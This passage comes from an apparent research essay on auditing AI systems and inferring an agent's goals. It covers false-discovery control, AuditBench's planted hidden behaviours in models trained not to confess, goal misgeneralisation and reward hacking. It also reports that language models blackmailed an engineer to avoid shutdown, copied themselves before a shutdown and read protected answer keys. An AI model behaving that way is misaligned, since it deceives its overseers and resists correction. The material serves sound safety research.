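Here A is the largest average e-value of a false hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, M is the maximum number of hypotheses, and P is the probability that a false one reaches the ceiling. In one of their examples, with a target of 5 per cent, a ceiling of 200 and at most 30 hypotheses, A is about 1 and P is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2 per cent. More detailed labels weaken the guarantee, because a false hypothesis with a label just below the ceiling has a high average e-value. In one setting with three labels, the bound is 28 per cent. In the experiments, they calculated the guarantee from the labels each run actually produced. This guarantee fails if any false hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and they estimate that the probability of this was about 3 per cent on average.

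The proof relies on four assumptions. The auditor must fix the limits for freezing in advance, and the selector must see only the labels. The p-values of false hypotheses must follow a known distribution, which a little added randomness can ensure. Finally, each response must depend only on its own prompt. This last assumption is reasonable for a language model that starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, but not for an agent that keeps a memory or continues to learn.

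| Method, with a 10 per cent target where it has one | Text: replicated | Text: false discovery rate | Images: replicated | Images: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no correction | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent, half the queries for testing | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Round-by-round search, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
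| Report every hypothesis that reaches 10 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

The fairest comparison for DISCO is the round-by-round search that fixes K in advance, because the two methods work in much the same way. DISCO found over 60 per cent more true patterns than that search. Almost none of the gain came from Symmetry, where both methods found about one pattern per run.

DISCO's scores are averages over two variants. The open variant lets the selector see exact e-values and summaries of the responses, but its guarantee is weaker. On the text tasks, the variant with hidden responses found 8.9 true patterns and the open variant found 5.3. On the image tasks, they were nearly equal. Hiding the responses therefore does not seem to have reduced the number of true patterns found, much as one-bit feedback did not hurt the performance of the agents that Bertran, Roth and Wu studied.

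The simple rule in the last row of the table does not guarantee control of the false discovery rate. On average, as many as ten out of 100 false hypotheses could reach an e-value of 10, so the rule works only if many of the tested hypotheses are true, as was evidently the case here. When Madras and colleagues simulated a search in which true patterns were rare, the rule's false discovery rate exceeded the target, while DISCO's stayed below it. A search for an agent's goal is probably more like the simulation, since most of the 300 candidates will be wrong.

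All these replications used the same language model to search for a pattern and to verify it. If that language model tends to write prompts about gentle cats in a particular style, the style might produce the orange cats, and the pattern would still replicate. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not carry over to prompts written in another way.

### Auditors and planted behaviours

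Replication can show that a reported pattern is false, but not what the auditor missed. Researchers need to test the auditor on models whose hidden behaviour they already know to find that out. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier test of this kind, in which an automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such targets from one open language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the targets not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave one target for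 each combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confession.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. After investigating, it submitted up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess captured that behaviour. Each configuration had 16 runs per target.

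The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool has a helper language model write many text fragments, which the target continues outside the usual chat format. The target's training mattered at least as much. Averaged over the tools, success was 51.3 per cent on targets trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confession, and 22.2 per cent on those trained on conversations with the stronger method. A success rate measured on one kind of target may therefore be a poor guide to success on another, and nobody knows which kind most resembles an AI system that acquired a hidden behaviour by accident.

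Sheshadri and colleagues also found a *tool-to-agent gap*: a tool can bring up good evidence without helping the auditor to find the answer. They give three reasons:

- **The auditor neglects the tool.** When it had to write its own text fragments, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs.
- **The tool distracts it.** One tool supplied summaries of earlier test conversations, many of them about sabotage. Auditors who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Another tool altered the target's internal activations to make it more honest, and the target often admitted to faults that it didn't have.
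- **The auditor draws the wrong conclusion.** One target became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but auditors took it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

The last of these is a failure to propose the right hypothesis, which e-BH cannot correct because it only filters false hypotheses out of those already proposed.

AuditBench does not measure how often an auditor reports a planted behaviour in a target that has none. All 56 targets have one, and the auditor's instructions include this fact and encouragement to keep searching. Wrong guesses are not penalised, so a run with one correct guess and nine false ones counts as a complete success. The experiments at Google DeepMind partly fill this gap, because their self-report, uniform probing and investigator agent are adapted from AuditBench. Those methods reported many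 patterns that did not replicate (see the first table).

A side investigation in AuditBench had a similar result. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. One reported behaviour was real. Some targets finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message. A mistake in the training data had caused this, so the researchers corrected it, retrained the affected targets and repeated the experiments. They could not reliably reproduce any of the other reported behaviours, which appeared in less than 1 per cent of about 17,000 new responses.

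An audit can measure false accusations directly if it includes unaltered targets and the auditor isn't told which they are. Anthropic ran a blind audit like this on five language models, three that it had trained to sabotage its own work and two harmless ones. A human auditor, working with an automated one, had to identify the saboteurs. The design is right, but two harmless targets are too few to estimate a rate. Even if an auditor cleared both, its true false-accusation rate could be as high as 78 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level). To show that the rate is below 10 per cent, the auditor would have to clear 29 harmless targets without a mistake.

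The false-positive rate matters because hidden behaviours may be rare. Suppose that one target in 20 has a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor detects it 58 per cent of the time but also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other targets. Only about 13 per cent of the targets it flags would then have a hidden behaviour. The same kind of test would work for goals, using some agents trained to pursue a known goal and others that have none of the goals on the list.

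### From a replicated pattern to a goal

A pattern can replicate perfectly without showing what the target model is pursuing. The image generator that draws gentle cats in orange probably learned that association from its training pictures. In the Symmetry task, an image generator regularly failed to make delicate snowflakes symmetrical, presumably because it can't draw them accurately rather than because it prefers lopsided ones.

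Harmful behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits for behaviours such as tampering with evaluations. One language model had a tampering rate of 0.1 because it sometimes read a protected answer key after working out the answers, but the key didn't change what it submitted. In another scenario, the language models could copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. Several never did, but only because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so their score of zero isn't evidence that they would refuse to escape if they understood the situation.

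A goal also has to explain more than one pattern of behaviour, and evidence that a single goal causes several patterns has to come from new situations. Without that evidence, each pattern might have its own cause.

Applying e-BH directly to goals does not solve this, because the result depends on the null hypothesis. In the warehouse example, suppose the researcher had fixed the error rate at 0.1 for all three goals before seeing the twenty choices. If the null hypothesis is that the agent chooses by coin toss, the value goal would have an e-value of 1,574, the travel goal 175 and the deadline goal 0.24. With three hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, e-BH selects two goals if each has an e-value of at least 15, so it would select both value and travel. Neither would count as a false discovery, because the agent doesn't choose at random, but its actual goal is to keep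 a loading bay empty.

The researcher could instead use one goal as the null hypothesis for another. Against the travel goal, the value goal has an e-value of 9, below the 10 needed even if it were the only hypothesis tested. The two goals favour the same parcel in most of the twenty choices, and those choices don't affect the e-value. One more choice in which they favour different parcels would raise the e-value to 81 or reduce it to 1.

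## Testing candidate goals on behaviour in new situations

A holdout drawn at random from an agent's log cannot distinguish between two goals that favour the same action in every situation the agent has met. The likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however large the holdout is.

If the goals disagree only occasionally, a random holdout separates them, but slowly. Suppose that two goals favour different parcels in one warehouse choice out of 1,000, and that the agent follows its real goal nine times in ten. As with the value and travel goals, only the choices where they differ count, and each adds an average of 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76, to the logarithm of the ratio. Reaching a ratio of 100 to 1, which has a logarithm of 4.6, takes about 2.6 of these choices, or about 2,600 logged choices. A researcher who can arrange the parcels so that the goals disagree every time needs only about three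 choices.

### The coin and the wall

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the only reward was the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Reach the coin" and "go right" predict the same moves in all of these levels, so more levels of the same kind would not have distinguished the two goals.

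Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the reward it trained on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general version of the result. If a training environment doesn't distinguish between two goals, an agent trained in it may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

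Even with the coin moved, the raw success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, so the first figure is little evidence that the agent's goal is the coin. The coin often lies on the way to the right. Only levels where reaching the coin and heading right require different routes provide evidence about which goal the agent has.

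Moving the coin also doesn't distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues distinguished them by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so the true rate is probably above 97 per cent. But the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

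In another of their experiments, the agent was trained in mazes where the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. It was then tested in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way. An observer could not have learned from the training mazes that colour would matter more than shape.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much better at seeking it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Training on levels that would let an observer tell the two goals apart also teaches the agent the difference, so the training record of an agent that has learned the wrong goal is likely to lack such levels.

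### Four kinds of test

Tests on held-out behaviour differ in what they change. These examples use the warehouse agent, which seems to want to deliver value but is really trying to keep a loading bay empty:

| Test | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Score the goals on every fifth choice in the log | A goal that fitted the other choices by luck |
| New wording | Describe the same parcels in a table instead of sentences | A habit tied to the wording |
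| New domain | Have the agent dispatch taxis | A rule that holds only for parcels |
| Built disagreement | Put the cheap parcel in the loading bay and the valuable one on a shelf | Whichever of the two goals predicts the wrong parcel |

The tests become more demanding from the top of the table to the bottom, but the last test's power does not come from how unfamiliar its situations are. For example, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, rewarded language models for correctly answering multiple-choice mathematics questions where the answer was always option A. The goals "solve the problem" and "choose A" earn the same reward on every such question, including any that a random split would hold out.

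When the correct answers moved to random positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, still chose A 99 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 26 per cent, compared with 67 per cent after the same training with shuffled answers. Some larger Qwen models still solved the problems, so the same rewards had produced different policies. The written reasoning did not reliably reveal the policy either. A judge found that in about two thirds of the responses from Qwen2.5-3B, the model reasoned to the correct answer and then selected a wrong option, usually A.

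A new domain gave a similar result, with Qwen2.5-1.5B choosing A on 72 to 80 per cent of 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic. Mishra and colleagues then offered it a choice between a harmful option, in position A, and honest work. It picked the harmful option 84 per cent of the time. That is a long way from mathematics, but it still fits two explanations, that the training had corrupted the language model's values or that it was picking A. Swapping the options settled the matter, because the harmful choice fell to 0 per cent. The swap changed only the order of two lines of text, and it separated explanations that a change of subject had left tied. (They tried this on a single prompt, so the result says little about how the language model handles moral choices in general.)

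Repeating a request is a weaker test than any of these. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, study how an outsider could infer a user's private preferences from the choices their AI assistant makes. Suppose the assistant, asked for a restaurant, recommends vegetarian places. If it does so again when the outsider repeats the request, the first answer was not a fluke, but something specific to restaurants, rather than the user's diet, could still explain both answers. Asking the assistant to arrange catering is a better test, because if the user is vegetarian, the assistant should choose a vegetarian menu too.

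Their method counts a choice as evidence only when the request left the matter open. If the outsider asks for a steakhouse and the assistant finds one, that does not contradict the vegetarian hypothesis. The same rule is useful for testing hypotheses about an agent's goal. If the warehouse agent's instructions ask for valuable parcels first, sending them first is not evidence that the agent has a goal beyond following instructions.

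With hundreds of candidates, a program can look for the situations that divide them best. Singling out one goal among 300 equally weighted ones takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits of information. The agent's choice between two options supplies at most 1 bit, and only when half of the candidates favour each option. If the agent errs one time in ten, the maximum falls to 0.53 bits. At that error rate, the researcher should expect to need at least 16 situations, and more if no situation divides the remaining goals evenly. Li and colleagues found that choosing queries this way mattered more than the number of queries. With the same number, their method recovered more than its rivals did. The researcher also has to write down each goal's prediction before running the test.

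### Held-out flaws and held-out audits

A situation built so that candidate goals predict different behaviour can also test whether several behaviours come from one goal. In the Anthropic-led study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a known objective. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Each flaw was a kind of answer that reward models supposedly overrate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws, and afterwards it also exploited the flaws left out of that training.

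The general objective "do whatever reward models overrate" and a list of separate habits, one for each flaw, fit the agent's behaviour on the trained flaws equally well. Only the general objective predicts that the agent will also show behaviours that nobody rewarded, so its behaviour on the held-out flaws is evidence for that objective.

Alternatively, the language model may have learned from the documents, which also described the held-out flaws, that a certain kind of AI has all of these quirks. Training on some of them would then have brought out the whole character. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect in roughly these terms. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on the held-out flaws. To separate them, one could tell the language model that reward models now penalise one of the behaviours they used to favour. An agent seeking high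 scores should drop that behaviour, while a character with a fixed set of quirks should keep it.

Kutasov and colleagues had a problem of this kind in a real product. Anthropic's language models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different data sets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

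| Further training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have equally low scores. These tests alone can't show whether either version learned to behave well on principle or only in stories that resemble the test. In a broader automated audit, which used situations unlike the dilemmas, the version trained on advice did best, whereas training on look-alike dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour on the held-out measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider the look-alike training risky because it removes the symptom that would have revealed the problem.

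It is less clear why the advice worked, because the two data sets differed in quality as well as in subject. The obvious explanation is that the advice taught principles that carry over, but the difference in quality may also have contributed. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), training on the advice data left misbehaviour at 19 per cent.

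### Carry-over without a common goal

Behaviour trained in one setting often spreads to others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), rewarding a language model for gaming coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, and rewarding sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating learned in a number puzzle carried over to a standard programming test, where cheating works differently. Good behaviour also spreads, as when OpenAI trained language models on traits such as truthfulness and fairness and the models improved on over 80 per cent of more than 50 outside benchmarks.

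A single broad goal would explain any of these results, but so would other causes. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three language models towards each of 24 traits in turn and measured how the other 23 changed. The untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. Some of this movement was *drift*, a change that occurred whichever trait the researchers targeted. Some of it was hard to explain as the pursuit of a goal. For example, training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests in all three models.

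The obvious control is to train a second copy on harmless data of the same form and check whether the held-out behaviour increases in that copy too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for language models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training. It also measures general ability, because a damaged language model can look like a malicious one. Superficial features of the data also need checking. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned language models almost at once.

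How far a behaviour spreads also depends on how strongly it was trained. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the rate of a behaviour inside its training domain predicts its rate outside that domain, and that the curve is roughly the same for different families of language models. If one agent's behaviour spreads further than another's, the first agent may simply have learned it more thoroughly.

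### Measuring the remaining ambiguity

After a round of tests, several goals may still be in the running, and it would help to know how many. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate this for rewards inferred from a language model's text. In their main experiment, they trained language models to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the right answer. They then compared completions written before and after this training. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, R = θ·φ, and the probability that the trained version's completion is the preferred one is

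σ(α θ·Δφ)

where Δφ is the difference in features between the two completions, α is a fixed scale, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The method keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights θ instead of choosing one best set. A wide distribution means that many rewards would explain the text. Bou and colleagues divide the data into five rounds, start each round from the previous round's distribution, and track the distribution's volume using the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix. In an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, this logarithm was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after sequential inference, although accuracy was similar.

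The volume can shrink even when the data have not separated the tied goals, because the method treats the weights as independent of each other to keep the calculation manageable. Suppose one weight is for the coin and another is for the right-hand end of the level, and the two always occur together. The data then determine only the sum of the weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a variance of 0.01, the variance of each weight should fall only to about 0.50, because either weight could account for the whole sum. An approximation with independent weights puts it at about 0.01, so the measured ambiguity would almost vanish while "reach the coin" and "go right" remained tied. These figures assume normally distributed errors, so the Auditor's own formula would give different ones.

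The distribution also helps to flag unfamiliar text, where the inferred reward is unreliable. Uncertainty about the reward correlated strongly (0.989) with a text's distance from the training data. This is partly automatic when the reward is a weighted sum of features, since extreme feature values magnify any uncertainty in the weights, but the warning is still useful.

As a final check, Bou and colleagues retrained the original language model with the inferred reward. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by going off topic, repeating itself and breaking off. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Retraining is a demanding test because it searches for text that scores well, including text unlike anything in the data, so it tends to expose errors in an inferred reward.

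Gleave and colleagues' objection to judging a reward by training a learner on it applies here too. A real audit also has no true reward on which to train a comparison model, so the researcher can only compare the retrained language model with the one under investigation.

### Predicting from one kind of choice to another

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied several of the tests in the table to beliefs instead of goals. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision that depended on it.

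If a language model acts on a belief, one number z between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. For decisions with a stated or implied threshold τ, the formula is

logit P(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and α and β are fitted constants. The threshold came in three framings. "Screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent", "a missed case costs four times as much as a needless test" and "a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1" all imply a τ of 0.2.

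Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the likelihood answers and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable language models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, against 50 per cent by chance, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance. Weaker language models scored much lower. They then fitted the formula with one framing, one domain, or both left out, and predicted the missing part. For the most capable language models, the ordering was still close to perfect and the predictions explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. The weaker ones lost much more accuracy.

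These tests could have counted against the hypothesis. The strongest language model's decisions changed close to the threshold set in the instructions, which a vague inclination to say yes would not explain. A version with two hidden numbers predicted no better than the version with one.

One could likewise infer an agent's goal from one kind of choice and use it to predict another kind. But Smolin and Wilder's prompts usually stated the payoffs, which left only the belief to infer. An agent with an unknown goal may also have unknown beliefs, and then a wrong prediction could come from a mistake about either.

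*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this uncertainty remains even when the goal is known and the agent understands its present environment perfectly. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants as many good outcomes as possible. Some patients have good blood pressure and others do not. The researchers and the AI both know how often each treatment works in each group. The researchers want to predict which treatment the AI will choose for patients who all take an additional drug that gives them good blood pressure.

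| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, under either theory | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, if the AI holds the first theory | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, if the AI holds the second theory | 80% | 40% |

Both theories fit all the present data. Only two patients in five have good blood pressure naturally, so the data do not show how the other three would respond if a drug gave them good blood pressure. An AI with the first theory picks treatment 1 and an AI with the second picks treatment 0, even though they have the same goal. A researcher who sees a surprising choice should therefore give the agent the relevant facts about the new situation, or let it learn them by experience, before concluding that the goal was wrong.

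### Goals that depend on the context

A prediction may also fail because the agent pursues different goals in different situations. The original goal could then be correct in the situations where the researcher inferred it but wrong in others. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in an agent from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

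The agent's choice was partly predictable from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes parted. Across about 5,000 mazes, these distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes. Always predicting that it would was right in 71.4 per cent, so using the distances removed more than a third of the errors. Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels in the network that track the position of the cheese, and they could often send the agent to a different place by changing a single number in one of them. A goal of reaching the cheese if it is close, and the corner otherwise, describes this agent better than either goal alone.

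The objection is therefore sound, but a researcher could use it to defend any goal after any failed test. A researcher who adds "except in taxi dispatch" after the taxi test has done what the warehouse proposer did with the cold store. Conditional goals also enlarge the candidate set. Ten goals and 20 yes-or-no features of a situation allow 1,800 rules of the form "pursue one goal if the feature is present and another if it is absent". Such rules should be included among the candidates, but they have to predict new cases, as Mini and colleagues' distances did.

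Some evidence from language models may help predict whether a trained behaviour will spread to new situations. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 versions of two language models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request). Some behaviours appeared only with the prompt used in training, while others spread to all the prompts. The more a training prompt moved the model's internal state away from its default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt (correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models). The researchers measured this distance before training, so it could help to decide in advance how widely a candidate goal should apply.

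Small details can count as context. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model's beliefs can also differ between two runs of the same prompt. In Smolin and Wilder's data, about half of the variation in a language model's probability estimates for a single case depended on which line of reasoning it happened to write before giving the estimate. A log that leaves out the system prompt or the earlier reasoning may therefore mix choices that serve different goals or rest on different beliefs.

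After a failed prediction, the first check is whether the agent was still pursuing some goal, because the failure counts against the predicted goal only if it was. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is for an agent with some goal and for a fixed policy without one. In a small grid world, the path of an agent that went to the wrong square was millions of times more probable for an agent with a goal, whereas the path of one that had lost its way was somewhat more probable for a policy without a goal.

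The researcher can then return the agent to the original setting and change one feature at a time. If the old behaviour comes back, and switches at the same point whenever that feature changes, the goal probably depends on the context. If the warehouse agent prefers valuable parcels only while they are in the loading bay, "deliver the most value" was wrong in the warehouse too. If it prefers valuable parcels throughout the warehouse but ignores fares when it dispatches taxis, the goal still describes the warehouse log but does not predict how the agent dispatches taxis.

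## Registering candidate goals before the test

A researcher can nearly always explain away a failed prediction by blaming the context, the agent's beliefs or the wording of a prompt. This is harder if they have already stated publicly what each goal predicts and which result would count against it. *Preregistration* means making a dated public commitment to hypotheses, methods and decision rules before the test data exist. It has long been required for clinical trials. Psychologists adopted it after a large project repeated published studies and got significant results in only 36 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent of the originals.

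### Cheap runs and many defensible choices

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI experiments need registration even more than psychology experiments do. A researcher can rerun an experiment with AI agents in seconds for pennies, and can defend many different prompts, temperatures and rules for discarding answers. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but each new attempt takes time and money. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test set and metric leave few choices. Someone who keeps adjusting an agent experiment until the result looks right may not mean to deceive anyone, but the published paper will describe only the last version.

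To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for *anchoring*, the human tendency to give higher estimates after seeing a high number. Vaccaro combined nine language models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, making 2,430 versions of the experiment. A score of zero means no anchoring, and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three language models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

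Vaccaro calls this an illustration, and the range somewhat overstates the problem. The nine language models may really differ in how much they anchor, and the extremes of 2,430 noisy estimates will be far apart anyway. But a reader who sees only one result can't tell where in the range it falls. Goal inference adds more choices, such as the error rate and the interpreter that decides which action each goal favours.

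The economist John Horton and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the low cost. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that cost used to limit searching, and registration can now limit it instead. Researchers already register meta-analyses, which cost almost nothing to redo. Publishing the code is not enough, because rerunning the final version reproduces its result without revealing earlier versions. Low cost does make it easier for a sceptic to try other versions, but this helps only if someone actually tries them.

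### What the template asks for

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for these experiments. Researchers would record the exact version of the agent, because a name such as "GPT-4" covers several. For a model with downloadable weights, they would include a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does. They would also record the temperature and the limits on length, time and retries. The prompts must appear word for word, since small changes in formatting can affect the agent's behaviour.

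If a language model scores the answers, the template also requires the researcher to give its version and prompt. In a goal search, this requirement covers the interpreter. The researcher must also state in advance how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers. Otherwise, they could drop them, retry them or count them as failures, depending on which gives the better result.

The pilot history records how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results influenced the hypotheses. Trying fifteen wordings is legitimate, but the researcher may have kept the final one because it gave the expected answer. For goals, the history should include every proposal, even those that scored poorly. If the researcher plans to test several prompts or models, the template requires a full list in advance and a result for each, because three successes out of three are much better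 evidence than the best three out of six.

Finally, the researcher labels each analysis *confirmatory*, meaning that it tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, or *exploratory*. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond to misleading persuasion, reports that both of its registered hypotheses failed. The models' stated confidence fell when it was predicted to rise, and the predicted advantage of one measure of confidence over another was too small to distinguish from zero. The paper labels everything else exploratory, apart from two later registered studies.

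### IatroBench and its deviations

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is a preregistered study of what language models leave out of medical answers. Six models answered each of 60 scenarios ten times, and a score from 0 to 4 measured how much important information was missing. In 22 pairs of scenarios, the same case came once from a patient and once from a doctor. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a psychiatrist a schedule for tapering off a sedative but did not give one to a patient who was running out of pills.

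Before the main run, Gringras registered eight hypotheses and their tests on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry. The paper sets the registered plan beside what happened:

| Registered | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detailed scoring of all 3,600 responses, with no pilot data | 785 scores, of which 540 came from a pilot |
| No system prompt | "You are a helpful AI assistant" |
| Test for omissions by scenario, leaving out empty answers | Test by response, counting empty answers as the worst omission |
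| Test the patient–doctor gap for each model | Significant for three of five models; Gringras added a test of the average |
| Statistical comparison of models with more and less safety training | A description of three patterns of response |
| Check the scorer against physicians and revise its prompt if they agree too little | Not run |

Some deviations changed the results. All six models passed the omission test as Gringras ran it, but only five passed the registered version. The paper's main result was an average gap of 0.38 points between patients and doctors (p = 0.003), but that p-value came from the test Gringras added.

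The most important check, comparing the detailed scorer with physicians, is missing. That scorer was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models being tested. Two physicians scored 100 responses, but Gringras compared their scores with those of a different automated judge. The detailed scorer had scored only seven of those responses, averaging 1.43, while the physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are too few to support a conclusion, and the physicians used a more lenient rubric. Under the other judge, the average gap was still significant at 0.22, but the gap for Opus fell from 0.65 to 0.06. The evidence that patients get less information is therefore stronger than the evidence that Opus in particular withholds it.

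Registering the rule that excludes empty answers also helped. GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' prompts in the matched pairs. If those empty answers are counted as the worst omission, its gap is −0.52, so doctors appear to get less. If they are excluded, as registered, the gap is +0.41. Because the rule was in the registration, readers don't have to wonder whether Gringras chose it to get a positive number.

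Gringras also predicted in the registration that models with more safety training would have larger gaps, and reports that this prediction clearly failed. The correlation across five models was only 0.10.

IatroBench does not infer goals. Gringras suggests that training may penalize harmful statements more than omissions, but adds that the data do not test this explanation.

### The nearest studies to a registered test of goals

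Nobody seems to have published a preregistered test of an AI agent's goals. The researchers who studied the maze-solving agent did something similar. They wrote down their own predictions as they worked, and asked readers how likely it was that the agent had a single objective, several goals that depended on context, or something stranger. But they did not commit to a rule for deciding which answer was right.

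*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) registered its predictions before testing a related question, what language models' descriptions of themselves reveal. It recorded the predicted direction and size of 13 results, along with the text that would appear if each prediction failed, and then scored the test data once. Nine of the 13 predictions held.

A registration also needs a category for unexpected results. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) registered the prediction that agents with a fixed amount of random exploration would keep a good solution they had learned. None did, and three of the five training runs fit none of the three registered categories. A list of candidate goals likewise needs an outcome for an agent that follows none of them.

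### A registration for the warehouse agent

This registration is an invented illustration:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | One saved version of the warehouse agent, with its hash, temperature and full system prompt |
| Proposer | Name and version of the language model, its full prompt, and the 20 logged choices it read |
| Candidates | All 300 proposals: 4 kept and 296 discarded, with a reason for each |
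| Pilot | Every earlier test run, with its results |
| Scoring | The code, the interpreter's prompt, and the predictions below |
| New situations | 80 choices, 20 of each kind below, with the parcels listed in random order. A script will draw the details using a lottery number published a week after registration |
| Exclusions | Retry an unreadable answer once, then count it against every goal |
| Success | One goal predicts at least 16 of the 20 choices in *every* kind of situation |
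| Failure | No goal does. The paper will then say that none of the four explains the behaviour |
| Exploratory | Everything else, including any discarded or new goal |

The situations make the goals disagree, and each entry is the parcel that the goal favours:

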